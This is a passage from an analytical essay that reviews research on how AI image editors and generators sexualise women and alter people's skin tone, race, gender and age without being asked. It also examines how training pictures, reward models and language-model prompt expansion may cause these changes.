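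Differences in clothing are a better rival explanation. A man's suit jacket nearly always comes with matching trousers, so the jacket more or less determines what belongs below it. A woman's jacket may go with trousers, a skirt or a dress. The bare legs below Hanson's parliamentary outfit could simply reflect that many women wear dresses to work, as Wilson acknowledged when he noted the difference between men's and women's formalwear. But this doesn't explain the briefs in Allan's result, since few women would wear them without trousers or a skirt in a professional portrait. Nor does it explain why the men in T-shirts always got long trousers, since T-shirts also go with shorts.

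A tool that took no notice of gender could still expose more women. Suppose, for illustration, that it adds a bare midriff to 40% of photos with a sleeveless top and to 5% of all others, for men and women alike. If half of women's photos and a tenth of men's show sleeveless tops, the overall rates are:

- women: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%
- men: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%

Women would get a bare midriff more than two and a half times as often as men. To fix the tool, an engineer needs to know whether the top or the wearer's gender causes the difference. For the women in the pictures, the overall rate matters more, even if the software would have done the same to a man in that top.

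The person judging the fills may also have a double standard. When Dunstan and Ortolan expanded a photo of a male colleague, one result showed him in a shirt with several of the top buttons undone. On a man this looks casual, and few viewers would call it sexualised. On Laraki's poster, a more open blouse was a large part of the complaint. The underwear made her picture worse, but a fair comparison would still have to count undone buttons the same way in both pictures.

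Comparing the same person under two gender settings removes some of these difficulties. A reporter for MIT Technology Review (2022) came close to doing this with Lensa, an app that used the popular image generator Stable Diffusion to turn people's photos into stylised portraits, or avatars. Of her 100 avatars, 16 were topless, and another 14 showed her in very skimpy clothes and sexualised poses. When she told the app she was male, the avatars were clothed and looked more like her.

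Her face was the same in both cases, so neither her features nor the way her photos were cropped can explain the difference. The reporter thought the male setting probably used different prompts. If so, the difference may come from the text the app's makers wrote, the image model's response to that text, or both. Users never saw those prompts, and what they asked for was equally innocent under either setting.

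Lensa's maker, Prisma Labs, said that people of all genders faced "sporadic sexualization". That may be true, but 30 avatars out of 100 is hard to call sporadic. Gender may not be the whole explanation. The reporter, an Asian woman, wrote that the app gave her colleagues flattering pictures as astronauts and warriors, while many of hers looked like generic characters from anime or video games. Her account doesn't give the rate for her female colleagues, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from gender and how much from ethnicity. The art style may also have contributed, because Lensa produced stylised portraits rather than ordinary edits, and some styles of fantasy art often show scantily dressed women.

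### What image generators have learned

Larger studies have examined the models that such products are built on. In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested nine versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with their captions. Stable Diffusion used part of CLIP to interpret written requests.

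One experiment concerned women at work. Wolfe and colleagues collected 20 pictures each of female and male scientists, doctors and chief executives, leaving out any that were sexually suggestive. They then measured whether CLIP placed each picture closer to descriptions such as "person to undress" or to job descriptions such as "business leader". The size of the bias was

d = (average association with sex for women − average for men) / standard deviation across all the pictures.

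The women's pictures had a significantly stronger association with sex than the men's in eight of the nine models for business, seven for medicine and three for science. The highest effect size (d) was 1.20, and a d above 0.8 is conventionally considered large. All the pictures were ordinary professional ones, so the women's clothes are an unlikely explanation. The result doesn't show that an editor would undress a female executive, because an association inside CLIP is only one of many influences on the final picture.

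Wolfe and colleagues also gave two image generators prompts of the form "a [age] year old girl" or "boy", with ages from 12 to 18, and made 100 pictures for each. For an 18-year-old girl, automatic filters flagged 42% of Stable Diffusion's pictures as sexualised. For boys, the share did not exceed 9% at any age with either generator. When two researchers checked a sample from the other generator by hand, both flagged more pictures than the filters had, so oversensitive filters probably did not inflate these figures.

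The wording of the prompts may explain part of this gap. Pornographic websites use phrases like "18 year old girl" far more than most other sites, and a model trained on web captions would learn the association. Someone who expands a photo with an empty prompt box supplies no such phrase, so the finding applies less directly to the cropped portraits in Wilson's test than to requests that mention a girl or a woman.

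Newer generators may treat women and men more alike. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 (a later version of the generator in Wolfe and colleagues' study) and F-Lite, whose developers say they trained it only on safe-for-work pictures. The prompts asked for full-length photos of a man, a woman or a non-binary person with a positive, neutral or negative trait, such as "a woman with narrow lips" (neutral). Sixty women and non-binary people in Britain rated 1,200 of the pictures from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (not safe for work).

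Dinkar and colleagues may have reversed the direction of a result that would be strong evidence against a bias towards sexualising women. They report that pictures of women from neutral prompts were rated significantly less sexualised than those of several other groups, including men described in positive terms. The comparisons come from a function in statsmodels, a statistics package, which normally subtracts the first group's average from the second's. The table lists men with positive prompts first, women with neutral prompts second, and a difference of +0.621. If the table follows that convention, the women's pictures were rated more sexualised than the men's.

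The comparison between women and men under neutral prompts doesn't depend on the direction. Their average ratings differed by only 0.045 points on the six-point scale, which could easily be chance. This is the best evidence that a modern generator doesn't have to sexualise women more than men when the request is neutral.

Across all the prompts, about 22% of ratings still fell in the upper half of the scale, towards unsafe for work, although none of the prompts asked for anything sexual. A tool that exposes men and women equally often still exposes people who didn't agree to it. The prompts were text requests for a whole person, so the generators never had to fill in a real woman's clothes from a picture of her face.

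### Current editors

A search in December 2026 found no audit of expand or fill tools that run on models from 2025 or 2026, so the rate at which current products sexualise women unasked is unknown. It could be well below what Wilson found, because developers have had nearly three years of complaints to learn from and some now check finished pictures for sexual content. It could also have risen, since *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that steering image generators with reward models made them show more bare skin, especially on women.

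Counting the sexualised pictures that people post would not show how often editors sexualise women unasked. In the deliberate requests to Grok that Fontana and colleagues categorised, 60.4% asked for more revealing clothing or more exposed skin, and 10.3% asked the tool to enlarge or otherwise alter parts of the body. Laraki and Purcell complained about much the same changes, so researchers would need the original photo and the request to tell whether the user had asked for them.

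Adobe has access to the model and could run Wilson's test on thousands of invented faces. It was already testing the model for stereotypes in 2024, so it may have the figures needed to answer the question for Photoshop.

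## Do editors change skin tone, race, gender or age unasked?

Editors can also change a person's skin tone and eye color unasked. In July 2023 Rona Wang, who is Asian-American, uploaded a selfie to the image tool Playground AI and asked for "a professional LinkedIn profile photo". According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the result was nearly identical to the selfie, except that her skin was lighter and her eyes were blue. She wondered whether the tool thought she "should become white to become more professional". The OECD's *AI Image Generator Alters Asian Student's Race in Headshot, Exposing Racial Bias* (2023) classifies the case as direct harm because the result was unusable and offensive to her.

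To measure how often editors make these changes unasked, and whether they do it more to some people than to others, researchers give an editor the same request for many different faces. If the request has nothing to do with race, gender or age, those features should stay the same.

In *New Job, New Gender?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) automated this test with a program called BiasPainter. They chose 54 photos, three for each combination of three races, two genders and three age groups. They tested six models, two of which, Midjourney and DALL-E 2, were closed commercial products. They asked each model to edit every photo using 228 short descriptions of jobs, objects, activities and personality traits, such as "a person who is a lawyer". Ten people had first rated the words so that the researchers could drop any that seemed tied to race, gender or age.

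Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Demographic Misrepresentation in Image-to-Image Portrait Editing*, used newer editors and longer requests. They took 84 portraits from FairFace, a public collection of labelled face photos, one for each combination of seven races, two genders and six age groups. Ten of their 20 requests gave the person a job, from senior executive to cleaner, and the other ten concerned ageing, disability or hardship, such as needing free meals. They ran every request on each portrait with three open-weight editors, which anyone can download (FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit). Two vision-language models then compared each of the 5,040 edits with the original and scored it on scales from 1 to 5.

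Seo and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an edit can fail:

- **Soft erasure:** the editor returns a picture but ignores the request or barely carries it out. In one example, a request to show someone as a wheelchair user changed nothing.
- **Stereotype replacement:** the editor adds a stereotyped feature that nobody requested. In another example, a request to show someone as a cleaner changed the person's gender.

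Soft erasure affected 21.6% of Step1X's edits, 6.2% of FLUX.2's and 3.0% of Qwen's. Ignoring edits makes an editor look better at preserving people than it is, as with FLUX 3 in Ilyosbekov's experiment. Step1X changed the person's apparent race in 8.0% of edits, compared with 9.2% for Qwen and 13.4% for FLUX.2. If none of the ignored edits changed anyone's race, the rates among the remaining edits were 10.2% for Step1X, 9.5% for Qwen and 14.3% for FLUX.2.

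### Skin tone and race

Across the three editors, 62 to 71% of the edited portraits had lighter skin than the originals. This happened to 72 to 75% of Indian and Black portraits, 54% of East Asian ones and 44% of White ones. Changes of apparent race were rarer but even more lopsided. The table shows how often each editor made one:

| Race in the original | Average of the three | Step1X-Edit | Qwen-Image-Edit | FLUX.2-dev |
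|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 13.5% | 10.2% | 11.8% | 18.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 12.5% | 9.1% | 10.4% | 17.9% |
| Black | 11.8% | 8.9% | 9.7% | 16.7% |
| Latino | 10.9% | 8.4% | 9.1% | 15.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 10.6% | 7.8% | 8.9% | 15.1% |
| East Asian | 7.7% | 6.2% | 7.3% | 9.6% |
| White | 2.2% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 1.3% |

Seo and colleagues summarise the gap as 14% for Indian portraits and 1% for White ones. The averages in the table are 13.5% and 2.2%, so the true ratio may be nearer six to one than fourteen to one. Each race also had only 12 portraits, so a few unusual faces could shift its figures by several percentage points. However, the races rank in much the same order for all three editors, and White portraits have the lowest rate each time.

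Seo and colleagues found the shift towards lighter skin and White features in every category of request, not only those involving job titles. A model trained on images of mostly White executives may lighten a person when asked to turn them into an executive, but that stereotype doesn't explain why someone receiving free meals should become paler. In the earlier notation, a link between "executive" and White faces would act through the request, p(r | m, v). A shift that appears whatever the request is more likely to come from p(m | v), the model's general expectation of what people look like.

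Closed image generators have a similar default. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5 overwhelmingly produced White, light-skinned people when the prompt didn't mention race. Those models were generating people from scratch, so the tendency should be weaker in editing, where a photo constrains the result. The default could come from the training images or from later training to make outputs more appealing, and these experiments can't show which.

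Lighting may explain some of the paler skin. Replacing a dim room with a bright office brightens any face in the picture, which could be why 44% of White portraits also became lighter. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* also found that cosmetic styling affected measured skin tone, especially for women. Lighting explains the changes of race less well, because the scoring instructions for race concerned facial features.

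Seo and colleagues had 30 people check 500 of the edits, with three people rating each. On race, people's scores were close to those of the vision-language models. For FLUX.2, people's scores averaged 1.52 and the models' 1.62, where 1 means no change. The skin tone scores are harder to interpret because people may have used a different scale from the models. On the models' scale, 3 meant no change and higher scores meant lighter skin. The models' scores averaged about 3.5 to 3.6 and people's about 3.2, so if both used the same scale, people saw roughly a third as much lightening. But the question printed in the paper asked people only whether the skin tone had changed, from "no" to "yes, significantly". If that was the scale they used, their answers don't show whether the skin became lighter or darker.

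The human scores differed significantly between races, which supports the finding of unequal treatment better than it supports the figure of 62 to 71%. But the raters often disagreed with one another. The raters and the models also received a label giving the race of the person in the original image, which may have primed them to find a change.

BiasPainter's results for skin tone were less uniform. It measures skin tone as the average brightness of the face, excluding the eyes and mouth, in grey levels. Given the word "clumsy", Stable Diffusion 1.5 lightened faces by an average of 35 levels, more than the average gap of 30 between the White and Black people in the original photos. InstructPix2Pix, a research model, lightened people by 24 levels for "CEO" and darkened them by 32 for "taxi driver" and 44 for "bartender". Midjourney also darkened taxi drivers, by 24 levels, and lightened estate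 agents by 20.

These changes look like stereotypes about class and race. They may also reflect the settings, since bars are dim and many taxi pictures are set at night. Average brightness can't distinguish a darker complexion from a darker room. Five people who checked 300 of the edits agreed with BiasPainter 90.8% of the time, but they judged only whether the skin looked lighter or darker, not why. The sample also left out borderline changes in skin tone and age, so accuracy across all edits was probably lower.

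### Gender and age

BiasPainter's results for gender follow more familiar stereotypes. A photo scores +1 if a man becomes a woman, −1 if a woman becomes a man and 0 otherwise, and a word's score is the average. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, "nurse", "secretary" and "receptionist" all scored 1.0. With a later version, Stable Diffusion XL, "CEO" and "electrician" scored −1.0.

A score of 1.0 presumably means that every man became a woman. The published formula implies an average over all 54 photos, but half of them already showed women, so the highest possible score would then be 0.5. Wang and colleagues also list only gender scores that are multiples of one ninth, which fits nine photos of each gender better than 27. All six models changed gender in the same direction for "nurse", so the direction is probably not an accident of the sample, but the exact scores are less reliable.

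Averaged over the words in each category and ignoring direction, the gender scores of the commercial models ranged from 0.07 to 0.12 for DALL-E 2 and from 0.29 to 0.42 for Midjourney. The type of request may also have exaggerated the problem, because "A person who is a CEO" describes a finished picture and doesn't tell the model to keep the person in the photo. InstructPix2Pix, a model designed to follow editing instructions, had the lowest overall bias score of the six, though it still turned people into men when asked for a fisherman and into women when asked for an estate agent.

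The newer editors kept a person's gender in most cases. In the main experiment by Seo and colleagues, the average score for gender change was between 1.20 and 1.41 on a scale from 1 (no change) to 5 (complete change). One of the 20 requests placed the person in an area reserved for pregnant passengers, so the editors may have made some of these changes to fit the request.

A second experiment produced much more striking figures. Seo and colleagues adapted 50 sentences from WinoBias, a test of gender stereotypes in language software, each describing two people at work. Half concerned jobs associated with men, such as mechanic, and half jobs associated with women, such as nurse. The researchers paired each sentence with one portrait of a man and one of a woman. FLUX.2 followed the stereotype in 84% of cases and Qwen in 86%, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased editor.

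This doesn't mean that these editors change the gender of 85% of the people they give a job. The editors apparently received both portraits at once, since Seo and colleagues excluded Step1X for not accepting several pictures. An editor could follow the stereotype by making the man the mechanic and the woman the nurse, without changing either person's gender. The paper's appendix also lists the pronoun "he" for the first half of the sentences and "she" for the second half. If the editors received those pronouns, they were a legitimate indication of who should have which job.

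BiasPainter found large age changes in both directions. Its scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 correspond to an average of 31 years added for "artist" and 22 years removed for "model". The word "brave" added 36 years and turned every man into a woman. That matches no common stereotype, so some of these associations are probably quirks of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The editors that Seo and colleagues tested had average age scores between 2.89 and 3.00, where 3 means no change, so they had no strong overall tendency to make people older or younger. However, opposite changes may have canceled out in these averages.

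### Smaller changes that add up

Many unrequested changes don't affect a person's race or gender. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, counted changes to hair, facial hair, glasses, hats and the direction of the head. They used 1,066 photos from two collections of celebrity portraits, CelebA and CelebSET, and put each photo through sequences of four edits, with each edit after the first applied to the previous result. One sequence asked for a bob, then bright red hair, then black hair, then light brown. Six editors produced about 200,000 sequences, or around a million pictures counting the starting photo in each sequence.

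After every edit, Nair and colleagues used a vision-language model to record eight features of the person, such as hair colour, hairstyle and beard. They counted unrequested changes, or overedits, in an overediting matrix, which has 35 rows for what the user requested and the same 35 categories as columns for what else changed. For example, if the user asks for red hair on a clean-shaven man with black hair and the edited image also gives him stubble, the count in the "red hair" row and "stubble" column goes up by one. A final count of 645 in that cell would mean that the editor added stubble to 645 people who should only have received red hair.

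The matrix shows which changes go together. The overediting rate measures how many there are:

overediting rate = number of unrequested changes / number of edits requested.

Two unrequested changes in a sequence of four edits give a rate of 0.5, or 50 per 100 edits. The average rates were:

| Editor | Access | CelebA, per 100 edits | CelebSET, per 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) | closed | 13.8 | 19.3 |
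| SeedEdit 3.0 | closed | not tested | 17.8 |
| Bagel | open | 15.7 | 20.6 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext Pro | closed | 17.8 | 20.9 |
| Qwen-Edit | open | 21.6 | 27.9 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | open | 64.0 | 68.4 |

Nair and colleagues summarise this as about 25 overedits per 100 edits. Without FLUX.1 Dev, which its developers optimised for generating pictures rather than editing them, the averages fall to about 17 for CelebA and 21 for CelebSET. Even at Nano Banana's lower rate, making four edits to each portrait produces about one unrequested change for every two portraits.

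Editors often changed hair colour along with hairstyle. When asked for a bob, several also made the hair straight or brown, although a bob can be curly and any colour. When asked for curly hair, they sometimes made it brown too. Nair and colleagues think the editors learned these combinations because they often occur together in training pictures. For a woman with tightly coiled black hair, a straight brown bob would change features that many people associate with race, even if her skin and face stayed the same.

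The faces also became less recognisable. Nair and colleagues used face-recognition software to compare each result with other photos of the same celebrity. For most editors, similarity averaged 22 to 33% lower across the four edits than in the starting photo. Some of this drop was unavoidable, because the researchers had picked starting photos that matched another photo unusually well, and a new hat or pose can lower the match. But similarity kept falling with each edit, and they advise against sequences of more than three or four edits.

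*On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) gives an example in which a picture of a chef is edited ten times in a row. When the model was trained without the part of the paper's method that preserves identity, the chef's appearance began to drift at the first edit, and by the tenth the chef looked like a substantially different person. The full method kept the chef more recognisable through the same ten requests. A user who compares each picture only with the previous one could easily miss such a gradual change.

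### Who gets the most unrequested changes

All the editors that Nair and colleagues tested made more overedits to men than to women in nearly every test. In CelebSET, which also has labels for skin tone, dark-skinned men usually fared worst. When the requests concerned hair, the closed editors made these numbers of overedits per 100 edits:

| Editor | Dark-skinned men | Next-worst group |
|---|---|---|
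| FLUX.1 Kontext Pro | 38.5 | 20.9 (dark-skinned women) |
| SeedEdit 3.0 | 33.3 | 17.0 (light-skinned men) |
| Nano Banana | 32.1 | 15.3 (dark-skinned women) |

The main exception was the hats and glasses test of Nano Banana, where dark-skinned women had 50.3 overedits per 100 edits and dark-skinned men had 32.9. Older people also had more overedits than younger ones in most tests. For hair requests on CelebA, for example, Nano Banana's rate was 20.0 for older people and 13.4 for younger ones.

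The difference between men and women may be partly due to the features Nair and colleagues tracked, since two of the eight are the moustache and the beard. An editor can remove a man's goatee or turn it into a full beard, but most women have no facial hair to alter, so their portraits offer fewer opportunities for an overedit. Counting changes such as added make-up, jewellery or smoother skin might narrow the gap or reverse it.

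Facial hair can't so easily explain why dark-skinned men had about twice as many overedits as light-skinned men. A more serious concern is that the 95 CelebSET photos of dark-skinned men showed only 16 individuals, so a few men with distinctive hair or beards could have a large effect. The finding about age is better supported, because the CelebA photos showed 116 older people and 375 younger ones.

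The software that recorded the features may also have been less reliable for some groups. It matched human annotators' labels on about 80% of features. Most of its errors must have repeated from one picture to the next and so cancelled out, because random errors would have produced about two false overedits per edit, many times the reported rates. The errors may have repeated less consistently for people with very short hair. When annotators judged hair to be neither straight nor curly, as with a buzz cut, the software agreed in only two of 96 cases and assigned a type in the rest. If that type varied between pictures, the software would have recorded a change that never happened. Nair and colleagues report its accuracy overall and by feature, but not by race or gender.

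### Telling the editor what to keep

The simplest remedy is to tell the editor to maintain the person's gender, race and age. Wang and colleagues tested this instruction on the jobs with the most extreme bias scores. The average score fell for all six models, but the size of the drop varied. It fell from 0.98 to 0.40 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 0.86 to 0.65 for Midjourney. One job that had led Midjourney to turn women into men now had the opposite effect. Because the researchers had selected the most extreme results, some of the improvement would probably have appeared on a second attempt even without the instruction.

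Seo and colleagues tried a more specific instruction. They had a vision-language model describe seven aspects of the original face, including skin tone, nose shape and hair texture, and put this description before the request. One description began by telling the editor to maintain "deep brown skin with warm undertones". They avoided labels such as "Black" in case these triggered the associations they wanted to prevent.

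With FLUX.2, the description lowered the race-change score by 1.48 points for Black portraits, 1.23 for Indian, 0.56 for East Asian and only 0.06 for White. Seo and colleagues see this as further evidence that the editor treats White features as its default. They reject the explanation that there was nothing to correct in the White portraits, because a few of those had changed too. But FLUX.2 had changed the apparent race in only 1.3% of White portraits, which left very little room for improvement.

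The large reductions can't be averages over all the portraits. FLUX.2's average race-change score was 1.62 and the lowest possible score is 1, so the average reduction could not exceed 0.62, but the reductions for the seven races average 0.87. They probably describe only edits that had already changed the person's appearance and, according to one passage of the appendix, the researchers reran such cases. Some of those edits would have come out better on another attempt even without the description.

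Human ratings of 500 pairs of edits from all three editors suggest a smaller effect. The description reduced the score for race change by 0.14 points on average and the score for gender change by 0.17, but it also reduced the score for carrying out the request by 0.43. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from editors changing less overall, including the changes requested.

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that users shouldn't have to list the features they want to keep. The tool could write that description itself, as the vision-language model did in the experiment. This would fit the view that an editor should change only what the user requested, and it would need no retraining. Seo and colleagues didn't test any closed editors, but the method should also work with them because it changes only the text prompt.

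### Why the results differ

Seo and colleagues and Nair and colleagues both found more unrequested changes to people with darker skin, but they measured different kinds of change. Nair and colleagues' overediting rate is based on a matrix of eight features that doesn't include skin tone, so an editor that lightened every face and changed nothing else would have a rate of zero. Seo and colleagues' scales for race and skin tone could miss other changes, such as a moustache added to every man.

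Nair and colleagues' results on recognisability are harder to reconcile with Seo and colleagues' finding that a Qwen editor changed the apparent race of Black people three times as often as that of White people. If editors often change Black people's apparent race, face-recognition software should recognise them less reliably afterwards. In Nair and colleagues' tests, only FLUX.1 Dev showed a consistent disadvantage for darker skin on this measure. With Qwen-Edit, the results were worst for women of both skin tones.

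The results most likely differ because the requests do. Adding a beanie requires little change to the face, while turning someone into a politician or a fashion model can lead the editor to alter the whole portrait. The measures may also detect different changes. Developers train face-recognition software to match people under different lighting, so it may fail to detect lighter skin that a human would notice at once.

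The strongest evidence about race comes from open-weight editors. For closed editors, Nair and colleagues provide good evidence of changes to hair and facial hair, but only BiasPainter measures skin tone, and the closed editors it tested, Midjourney and DALL-E 2, are several generations old. Companies have also replaced some of the closed editors Nair and colleagues tested. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026), a benchmark from October, already lists GPT-Image-2.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0. It is unknown whether any of these would still lighten Rona Wang's skin.

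None of the three studies extended a photo beyond its frame, as the tools did with Laraki and Purcell, and none measured unrequested changes to clothes. Seo and colleagues came closest, because many of their requests called for a new outfit, such as one for a professional athlete in "appropriate sportswear". But if an editor had put the men in tracksuits and the women in crop tops, both edits would have counted as successful on the study's scales.

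## Whether the defaults come from training pictures or from training for appeal

An editor that lightens skin or opens a blouse may be reproducing what was common in its training pictures. Its developers may also have made such results more common by later training it on people's judgements of which pictures look better. Or a language model may have added the detail to the user's request before the editor generated anything. The view that an editor should add whatever is most likely is easier to defend if "likely" means common in the world than if it means common on the web or attractive to the people who rated the pictures.

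### People in the training pictures

The most detailed evidence on scraped pictures concerns LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find nearly 200 million people in the collection and label their apparent gender and race. The software labeled about 42% as men and 35% as women. It labeled about 28% as white, four times the share labeled as Black, the next largest group, and could not assign a race to more than half.

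The captions also differ by the gender and ethnicity of the people pictured. Among pictures with crime-related words in the caption, the share of men was 57% higher than in the whole collection, and the share of Middle Eastern people was about three times as high. The topics most associated with White women included beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers, while those for White men included ice hockey and management.

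Girrbach and colleagues then checked whether models reproduce these patterns. For a long list of words such as "sailor", they calculated the share of women in pictures with that word in the caption, and compared it with the share in pictures that two early versions of Stable Diffusion generated from prompts such as "a picture of a sailor". A straight-line fit explained about 64% of the variation between words. This is good evidence that models learn these associations, though a straight line could fit just as well if a model exaggerated every imbalance. The test covered gender but not clothing, and the results for race were inconclusive.

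Pictures on the web may not reflect what is typical in the world. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), the same team gave five newer models prompts that didn't mention gender. Only about 9% of the resulting pictures of people gaming showed women, although the team cites research finding that the idea of gamers as mostly male is more stereotype than reality.

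Filtering explicit pictures out of a collection doesn't remove such imbalances. Suppose 10% of the pictures of women are nude and another 20% are revealing, compared with 1% and 4% of the pictures of men. If a filter deletes every nude, 22% of the remaining pictures of women are revealing (20 out of 90), compared with 4% of those of men. Women were six times as likely as men to appear nude or in revealing clothes before the filter, and are still more than five times as likely to appear in revealing clothes after it.

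Plain requests can trigger these associations. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for front-facing photos of women from different countries. They then used software to rate how sexually suggestive the pictures were, and the average scores were 0.77 for Venezuelan women, 0.39 for Indian women and 0.16 for British women. The requests differed only in the country, so the model had presumably learned to associate some nationalities with sexualised pictures.

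Some filters select training pictures for appeal. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures chosen with the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores how good a picture looks. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) found in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that pictures whose captions mention women were more likely than chance to reach the top-scoring subset, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to. The predictor doesn't simply reward nudity, since only 3 of 1,923 nude paintings in a collection of mostly modern art reached the top score band, compared with 693 of 14,112 portraits. But it was trained mainly on scores from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts, so their taste shaped the training pictures before anyone trained a generator on a reward.

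### What scores well

Reward models, which score pictures, often learn from human rankings. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, all presented as AI-generated. Two faces in each set were real photographs, which should have been of similar quality. People tended to rank the real face they found more attractive above the other, even when the instructions mentioned only fidelity and quality. The tendency was stronger when the instructions asked for their aesthetic preference.

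Mannering and colleagues then altered 40 features of faces one at a time and scored the results. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score for four of the five reward models trained on human preferences, including PickScore (0.64) and HPSv2.1 (0.68). It was not among the top five features for CLIP, the starting point for many of these models, so the correlation probably arose when developers trained them on preferences.

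*Bias at the End of the Score* examines what happens when a program pursues these scores. The experiments used text-to-image models that turn random noise into a picture in a single step. A method called ReNO leaves the model unchanged and searches for the noise ε that maximises

R(G(ε, p), p),

where p is the prompt, G(ε, p) is the picture the model makes from the noise and the prompt, and R is the reward model's score. The program generates a picture, calculates which small change to the noise would raise the score, makes that change and repeats the process 100 times. A penalty keeps the noise similar to ordinary random noise.

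To test for sexualisation, the researchers used prompts such as "full body photo of a female eating a pizza" and measured each picture before and after the search. A classifier rated how unsafe for work the picture was, and the researchers counted it as flagged unless the most likely rating was "neutral". They also calculated the skin exposure ratio:

skin exposure ratio = body skin / (body skin + face skin + clothing + hair).

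Each term is an area in pixels. If a portrait is 10% body skin, 20% face, 60% clothing and 10% hair, the ratio is 10%. Opening the collar so that skin replaces a twelfth of the clothing raises the ratio to 15%, a change a classifier might well miss. Face skin counts only in the denominator, because otherwise every close-up would look revealing.

PickScore had the largest effect. On average, the share of flagged pictures rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The paper writes these figures as percentages, but they are differences between the shares flagged before and after the search. The skin exposure ratio also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

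A larger rise for women doesn't prove that PickScore treats women differently. When developers train a model on a reward, the ideal result has the form

p_new(m) ∝ p_old(m) × e^(R(m)/β),

where m is a possible fill and β sets how close the new model stays to the old one. Suppose that revealing fills start at 10% for women and 1% for men, and that the reward triples the weight of a revealing fill for both. The share rises to 25% for women (0.3 / 1.2) but only to about 3% for men. In this example the training pictures create the gap and the reward widens it, without any double standard in the reward. The fill is also no longer simply the most likely one, because raters' taste has changed the probabilities.

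The evidence of unequal scoring is more direct for race. The researchers searched for noise that produced, for example, a Black woman from a prompt that mentioned only a doctor, and then optimised the score from a reward model. With HPS and ImageReward, more than 80% of the pictures first classified as showing Black people were afterwards classified as showing White people. Across all non-White groups, the share reclassified as White was 89.2% for HPS, 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP.

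When the researchers minimised the scores instead of maximising them, non-White people mostly stayed non-White, which suggests that the reward caused much of the change. They needed this comparison because the starting noise was unusual, and the models might have drifted back to their usual White faces under any optimisation. HPS and ImageReward also ranked White people highest in sets of closely matched pictures, even for prompts such as "dishonest". The exact percentages are less certain, because the researchers used CLIP both to find the starting noise and to classify race.

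None of these experiments involved editing a photo, so applying the results to editors is an inference. The inference is weakest when the photo shows most of the person.

Optimising for a reward can override even an explicit request. When Mannering and colleagues asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and optimised the result for the reward model HPSv2.1, average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

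### Do developers train editors this way?

Some image editors are trained to produce results that people prefer. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes an editor whose developers used HPSv3 as a reward for natural-looking results. HPSv3 is one of the four reward models whose scores had their strongest correlation with attractiveness. *EditReward* (2025) presents a reward model made for editing and trained on 200,000 expert-annotated preference examples, and *HP-Edit* (2026) describes a way to train editors on human preferences. *BeautyGRPO* (2026) does the same for face retouching, where users at least expect some beautification.

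Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, applied preference training to inpainting, the task closest to filling a gap in a portrait. They had two inpainting models generate several fills for each prompt, used reward models to score them, and trained the inpainting models to favour the highest-scoring fill over the lowest. The reward models had marked biases in brightness, composition and colour. HPSv2, for example, gave higher scores to bright pictures with vivid colours. Training on such a reward could lead an editor to brighten pictures and thereby lighten people's skin, which might explain some of the lightening that Seo and colleagues found.

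Editing rewards may also help preserve the person's likeness. According to *Can We Perform Online RL for Image Editing without Editing Rewards?* (2026), developers use reinforcement learning to improve consistency with the original picture as well as visual quality. If the reward for consistency is strong enough, replacing the person's face with a more attractive one will lower the total score.

A search in December 2026 found no test of how preference training changes an editor's treatment of the people in photos. The nearest evidence comes from video generators. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared two generators with versions trained further on human preferences. When the prompt named an ethnicity but not a gender, the share of men rose from about 74% to 76% in one pair and from 88% to 92% in the other. Ethnic diversity fell slightly in both.

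Mannering and colleagues found the opposite shift in gender. When they optimised 300 face pictures for HPSv2.1, 61 people changed from male to female and three from female to male. The two studies used different reward models and different subjects, as Cai and colleagues' videos showed people doing things such as baking and fishing. Preference training evidently doesn't push every model in the same direction.

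Training for appeal is also not necessary to produce the faults that users complain about. iGPT, which Steed and Caliskan tested, generated bikinis in 2020, before developers began training image generators on rewards for appeal. Mannering and colleagues list Bagel as a model without preference training, yet it often made unrequested changes in Nair and colleagues' tests.

### Requests that pass through a language model

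Many recent image models use a language model to interpret the request. The language model takes the user's words and a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and produces the numerical representation that guides the picture. Some services apparently also expand the user's text, since the public leaderboard that Mannering and colleagues examined lists both "qwen-image" and "qwen-image-prompt-extend".

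*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this step adds assumptions about people. The researchers gave text-to-image models neutral prompts such as "A botanist" and converted the language model's internal representation back into words. The words often included a gender that the prompt had not mentioned, but did so much less often when the researchers removed the system prompt.

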